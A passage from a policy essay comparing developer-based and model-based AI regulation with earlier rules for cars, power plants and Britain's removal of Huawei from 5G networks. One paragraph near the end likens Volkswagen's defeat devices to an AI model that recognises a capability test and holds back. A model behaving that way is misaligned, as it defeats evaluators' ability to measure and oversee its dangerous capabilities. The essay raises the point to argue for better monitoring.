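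They can still argue that the leading companies will usually develop a new dangerous capability first, as OpenAI reached V4-Pro's level well before DeepSeek did. If regulators learn about the capability from those companies' reports, they have at least a few months to prepare before cheaper models catch up. This works only if the leading companies find and report the capability and governments use the time. It would fail if a small company developed the capability first by a new method.

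A law could also combine the tests, covering any company that spends enough or whose model does well enough on a dangerous task. That would catch more newcomers, but it would bring back the measurement problems that the company test was supposed to avoid. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups the cost of compliance, so the law is less likely to protect leading companies from competition.

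Spending thresholds also become outdated. If the leading companies' budgets keep growing quickly, a $1 billion threshold will soon cover companies well behind them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers would have to adjust the threshold, though less often than one based on models.

Companies might split themselves up to stay below the regulatory threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, as banking law does when one owner controls several firms. There are so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would be easy to notice.

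### Capture by the companies that stay

A regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may come to adopt their views, especially if the companies have most of the expertise. Developer-based rules make this more likely, because the list of regulated companies hardly changes. The comparison with banks adds to this concern, since critics have often accused bank supervisors of being too close to the banks.

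In a blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI called for Congress to build a national law on the three state laws and to override state rules on the same risks. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but could not block them. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The blueprint also proposes rules that would cost OpenAI money or limit its freedom. Large developers would pay for a yearly independent audit, face penalties for breaking the rules, and give outside assessors information about how far their AI systems are improving AI development. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability. A company that wanted only a weak law would probably not propose these measures, though it might accept them in return for a single national rule that left release decisions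 with developers.

Companies can also capture model-based rules. They lobbied over SB 1047's threshold, and they would lobby over every update to it. Specific provisions may offer better protection, such as publishing the audits and letting states go further than the federal law, as Trahan proposed after the November election.

Some duties need a definition of a new model even when the law is addressed to companies. In its proposal, OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs another evaluation. A law can require regular reports without such a definition, but not a test before each release. A developer-based law with release tests would therefore face the problem that the Commission tried to solve with its one-third rule.

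### Models that someone else runs

The company that trains a model is often not the company that puts it in front of users. A law addressed only to OpenAI would not cover how Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into Copilot. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act addresses part of this problem by giving the AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose supplier, or another company in the same corporate group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office would normally oversee ChatGPT, while national authorities would normally oversee another company's product that uses an OpenAI model.

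This is a small step towards supervising companies, though the law still defines its duties by model. It works well for developers that sell directly to users, but less well for the cloud marketplaces and office software through which most businesses get new models. There, a national authority may have to judge a product whose underlying model changed the week before.

With open-weight models, there may be no company to regulate, because most people who retrain one will stay far below the EU's one-third threshold. The original developer remains responsible for the model it released but cannot control the copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think limits on who may possess powerful models would endanger personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. A developer-based rule can still govern the decision to publish the weights if it applies before release.

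## Cars, power plants and mobile networks: earlier rules aimed at the next generation

Governments held new products to stricter standards than old ones long before the EU gave existing AI models two extra years to comply. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, calls this practice vintage-differentiated regulation, in which the standard a car, factory or building has to meet depends on when it enters service. Stavins, a Harvard economist, finds such rules throughout American law, from clean water to workplace safety and building codes. Grandfathering is the most common form.

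Part of the appeal is that building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, at least in the short run. It also seems unfair to change the rules for people who have already built. Stavins thinks politics explains more. In the 1960s California's car owners successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to their existing cars, whereas nobody could organise the people who would buy a car five years later. Legislators can therefore put most of the burden on what Stavins calls "unbuilt factories". Established companies may welcome this, because they can keep running what they have while newcomers have to build to the strict standard.

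The argument that the window reopens for AI relies on the same political advantage, since nobody yet depends on the next model. It deals less with the units that a rule exempts, which turned out to matter a great deal for cars and power plants.

### Cars

Congress authorised national exhaust standards in 1965, starting with the 1968 models. A 1968 car could emit 34 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and a 1981 car only 3.4. Carmakers eventually met the limits with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into harmless gases and were not widely practical in the 1960s. David Evans writes in a 2016 essay for Equitable Growth, an economic research group, that regulators in the 1970s wanted to force the industry to develop such devices but did not specify how they should work. In that decade Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, claimed that the standards could stop American car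 production.

Production continued, and the pollution a new American vehicle emits per mile has fallen by more than 99 percent since the standards began, according to half a century of test results analyzed by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*. Average carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to half a gram in 2020. The paper attributes between half and all of the decline to the standards.

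Their evidence includes a natural experiment in California, which limited carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from cars in 1966, two years before the federal government. Cars sold in California became cleaner that year, while cars sold elsewhere did not until 1968. The carmakers already had the technology but did not fit it until a rule required them to. Similarly, in 1984 the carbon monoxide limit tightened for light trucks but not for cars, and only the trucks improved.

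The car industry persisted through all of this, as the AI developers do, with the same companies selling cars through the same dealers to people driving on the same roads. The companies objected loudly to the rule, but it worked because it required cleaner engines and left the rest of the system alone. A rule requiring fewer roads would have run into much more of the entrenchment Collingridge described.

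Regulators also kept checking cars after sale. Before a carmaker can sell a model, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets the standard, allowing for wear in the emission controls. Manufacturers later test samples of older vehicles, and the agency audits some of them. Between 1975 and 2008 the industry recalled about 80 million vehicles over emissions, roughly 16 percent of those sold, although some recalls involved only minor reclassifications. Engineers told Jacobsen and colleagues that the risk of a recall led carmakers to build in a safety margin.

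The air improved much more slowly than new cars did, because people keep their cars for a long time. S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) counted 289 million light vehicles in use in the United States, and owners scrap about 4.5 percent of them a year. At that rate, scrapping half would take about 15 years. The average age has risen from 6 years in 1970 to a record 12.9, according to Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years* (2026). British cars are younger, averaging nine years and ten months, but they are also ageing, according to SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*.

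Old cars also cause most vehicle pollution. In Colorado, whose emissions tests are unusually thorough, vehicles more than ten years old produced 70 to 80 percent of vehicle air pollution in 2014. Their catalytic converters had worn, and they had been built to weaker standards. Federal checks on cars in use stop when a vehicle is 10 to 15 years old, so most of the pollution came from cars that the standards barely covered.

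### The Gruenspecht effect

A strict standard for new cars can also keep old ones on the road. The economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out the effect in the early 1980s, and it now bears his name. It starts from an owner deciding whether to repair an old car. The owner will scrap the car if

*P* − *S* < *R*

where *P* is what the car is worth in working order, *S* is what a scrapyard would pay for it, and *R* is the cost of the repair. Suppose that a car is worth $3,000 in working order and $500 as scrap. The owner will pay for any repair that costs less than $2,500. Then a new standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones, and the price of this car rises to $3,400. A repair costing $2,800 is now worth paying for, so a car that would have gone to the scrapyard stays in use.

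Gruenspecht estimated the size of this effect for the 1981 standards in 1982, so most of his figures were projections. He expected the standards to reduce new-car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. For the first four years, total carbon monoxide emissions would be about 1 percent higher than without the rule and hydrocarbon emissions up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides would fall from the start. By 1990, carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower. Stavins concludes that the perverse result was temporary, but that the standards cut pollution by less than intended.

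The standards are worth keeping despite this effect, which is a reason to deal with old cars as well. Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the standards for 2004 to 2016 models had benefits 10 to 15 times their costs, and that introducing them a year earlier would have been worth another $20 billion to $30 billion. Charging owners a yearly fee based on their car's pollution would have been worth about $300 billion, mainly by sending the oldest and dirtiest cars to the scrapyard. American states and cities have tended to do the opposite. On average, they charged $40 a year less to register an 18-year-old vehicle than a 4-year-old one, although the older vehicle did about $700 more damage.

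Those fees would fall most heavily on poorer households, who drive older cars, though poorer neighbourhoods would also gain more from cleaner air. Legislators who wanted the fees would have to face the owners of older cars, whom they can avoid with a rule for new cars.

### Power plants

In the 1970s the United States applied the same approach to large factories and power plants. The Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme requires a new plant to keep its emissions as low as the best available control technology can achieve. An existing plant is exempt until its owner makes a major modification that increases its emissions. Stavins presumes that lawmakers expected pollution to fall as companies retired old plants and built cleaner ones.

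Companies had a reason to delay that replacement. In Stavins's simplest model, a firm runs a machine until the rising cost of maintaining it equals the revenue it earns. If a rule makes new machines more expensive by requiring controls, the firm will buy one only when it expects to earn more from it. The old machine earns the same higher revenue without the cost of the controls, so it stays profitable for longer, and its owner loses that advantage by replacing it.

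Studies of American power plants broadly support the model. Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, whose work Stavins reviews, found that environmental regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. Another study found that regulation delayed retirements and that the delay harmed the environment. The evidence on pollution is weaker, however. Nelson and his co-authors mostly found no significant link between a plant's age and its emissions, perhaps because new coal plants of the 1970s used fuel no more efficiently than those of the late 1960s.

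The exemption also affected which plants companies ran. After 1977 new coal plants had to run scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. Scrubbers cost so much to run that many older plants without them produced cheaper electricity. When demand was low, utilities cut output at the plants with scrubbers and kept the old ones running at full capacity.

Routine maintenance does not end a plant's exemption, but a major modification can, and for years the line between the two was unclear. In 1999 the EPA began enforcement actions against several utilities, alleging that they had passed off large life-extension projects as maintenance. The Bush administration began changing the programme in 2003.

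Uncertainty over the boundary discouraged useful work. If a repair lets a plant produce more electricity from the same coal, the owner will probably run it more often. Its projected emissions then rise, and the plant may lose its exemption even if pollution across the region falls. Some owners put off maintenance to avoid that risk, which made power cuts more likely. Makers of recruitment software that is exempt under the EU's AI Act may likewise hesitate over an update that would make it fairer, because they lose the exemption if they change the design significantly.

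Stavins prefers rules that treat old and new plants alike. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act did this for sulphur dioxide by capping total emissions and letting companies trade allowances, so the owner of an old plant has to weigh the cost of every tonne it emits. Developer-based rules for AI also treat old and new models alike. They cover everything a company runs, so it has no reason to keep an old model in service to avoid the law.

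New Source Review made individual new plants cleaner but did a poor job of cleaning up the industry as a whole. Stavins's account suggests this was because power plants wear out slowly, so old ones can dominate for decades.

### Mobile networks

Mobile phone companies replace their technology about once a decade. Britain's first 5G services began in 2019, and the government tried to use the change to limit the country's dependence on Huawei, a Chinese supplier that British security officials considered high-risk. In January 2020 the government decided to bar high-risk suppliers from the core of 5G networks, which routes calls and data, and to limit them to 35 percent of the outer part, which consists mostly of masts.

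The first 5G services depended on 4G, so the timing was worse than it looked when Britain had very little 5G equipment. A phone kept its control link to a 4G mast, while 5G antennas, often on the same mast, added speed. The two sets of equipment had to work together closely, so operators usually bought both from the same supplier. An operator with Huawei's 4G equipment had a strong reason to choose Huawei for 5G, because choosing a rival often meant replacing 4G equipment that still worked.

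US sanctions made the problem worse in May 2020 by restricting Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials then decided they could no longer vouch for the company's future products. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had installed by the end of 2027. BT told members of Parliament that it would need at least five years, and ideally seven, to do this without disrupting service. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, estimated that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

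| Deadline | What operators had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment | In force from that date |
| January 2023, later moved to the end of 2023 | Remove Huawei from the core | BT narrowly missed it |
| End of 2027 | Remove Huawei from all of 5G | Not yet due |

BT missed the deadline to remove Huawei from its core network because some 2G and 3G traffic still passed through Huawei's equipment, though about 99 percent of its core traffic no longer did. The government never ordered operators to remove Huawei from their older networks, which it expected to eventually disappear.

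The purchase ban was easier to carry out than the removal order because it covered equipment that nobody had yet bought. Removal will have taken more than seven years from the July decision, which is most of the life of a mobile generation. Operators must also now choose mainly between two suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. Even so, the rule has achieved more than a similar order would have a few years into 5G, when operators would have had far more masts to clear. The change of generation made it cheaper to exclude Huawei, but it was still expensive because 4G had already tied the operators to the company.

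The Pentagon removed Claude in about seven months, although it too had to rebuild software that depended on its old supplier. Changing the model required no work on phone masts, and rival developers were already selling comparable models.

### Three variables

The cases differ in how quickly new units replace old ones, whether the old ones stay in use, and whether the suppliers and infrastructure carry over. The table separates hosted AI models, which customers reach through the developer or a cloud service, from open-weight models because they differ in whether old models stay in use.

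| Case | Speed of turnover | Do old units stay in use? | Do suppliers and infrastructure carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Slow. Average age 12.9 years | Yes, and they cause most of the pollution | Yes |
| Power plants | Very slow. Decades | Yes, and the exemption prolonged their lives | Yes |
| Mobile networks | About ten years per generation | Yes. 4G runs alongside 5G | Yes, unless a government excludes the supplier |
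| Hosted AI models | Fast. A year or two in service | Rarely, once the developer withdraws them | Yes |
| Open-weight AI models | Fast for new releases | Yes, for anyone who keeps a copy | Partly. A copy needs chips but no supplier |

How quickly old units are replaced determines how long a rule about new units takes to have its full effect. Stavins lists a product's natural life as one of the main things that make vintage rules harmful, because a longer life gives owners more opportunity to delay replacement. He worried that the problem was growing for cars because they were lasting longer. Hosted AI models are replaced very quickly, so exempting existing ones does little harm.

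Exempting existing AI models also protects established companies less than exempting old power plants did. The owner of an exempt coal plant could go on selling cheap electricity for decades while newcomers paid for scrubbers. An AI developer that relied on an exempt model would soon have a product well behind its rivals'. It has to keep releasing models that fall under the rule, so it has less reason than the coal company to want harsh rules for new plants or models.

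Whether the same suppliers remain from one generation to the next matters most when a rule targets the suppliers themselves. Exhaust standards worked even though the carmakers stayed in business, but Huawei's presence in 4G was the main obstacle to Britain's rule intended to remove Huawei. In AI, a requirement to test the next model or put a filter on it resembles the exhaust standards. A rule meant to reduce the power of the largest developers resembles the British one, and a new model would help only to the extent that it made customers reconsider whom they buy from.

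### Where the comparison fails

A carmaker cannot switch off a car it has sold. A recall depends on millions of owners taking their vehicles to a garage, and standards for new cars reached the whole fleet only as older cars wore out. A developer can withdraw a hosted model at once, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, so a government willing to act against old models need not wait for new ones to replace them.

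The Gruenspecht effect would also have different consequences for AI. If a strict rule made new models more expensive or delayed them, some customers would stay with old ones for longer, until the developer withdrew them. Keeping old cars does harm because they are dirtier than new ones, but old models are less capable, which makes them safer when the danger is something like expert help with a biological weapon. In Stavins's account the delay is a drawback, but it could be what an if-then commitment is meant to achieve.

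The effect would still do harm where newer models have better safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests for help with cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol did. A rule that kept customers on the older model would keep them from using Astra's greater abilities but leave them with weaker refusals. Whether that is a good trade depends on which model does more harm with its safeguards in place, and nobody has published that comparison for these two models.

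Pollution is also much easier to measure than an AI model's dangerous capabilities. The federal test specifies the fuel and the car's speed at every second of a 30-minute run, so the EPA can compare a 1975 car with a 2020 one. Tests for dangerous capabilities have changed with almost every generation of models.

Even a good test can be cheated, and Volkswagen paid $22 billion over cars that cheated on emissions tests. Such cars typically carry a defeat device, software that turns on some of the pollution controls only when it detects a test. Roadside sensors that measure passing cars' exhaust are believed to be immune to this because they observe ordinary driving. An AI model that could recognise a test and hold back would pose the same problem, so it may also help to monitor models in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. However, roadside readings are imprecise for any single car,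 and a regulator who wants to know whether a particular model can help build a weapon needs a precise answer.

Harm from AI also doesn't always add up the way harm from cars does. One old car does little damage, so a standard can succeed by lowering the average while millions of exempt cars are still on the road. Some AI harms, such as those from biased hiring tools, are similar, and replacing most of the old models would remove most of the problem. But if a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a single copy in the wrong hands might be enough.

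Rules aimed at the next generation leave a bigger gap for open-weight models than for cars, because the models can be copied. A carmaker sells a known number of polluting cars, and all of them eventually wear out. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can make more copies at almost no cost, and the copies do not wear out. A rule for the next release does not affect those copies. If there is an early window for governing such a model, it closes when the developer publishes the weights, even if nobody depends on the model yet.
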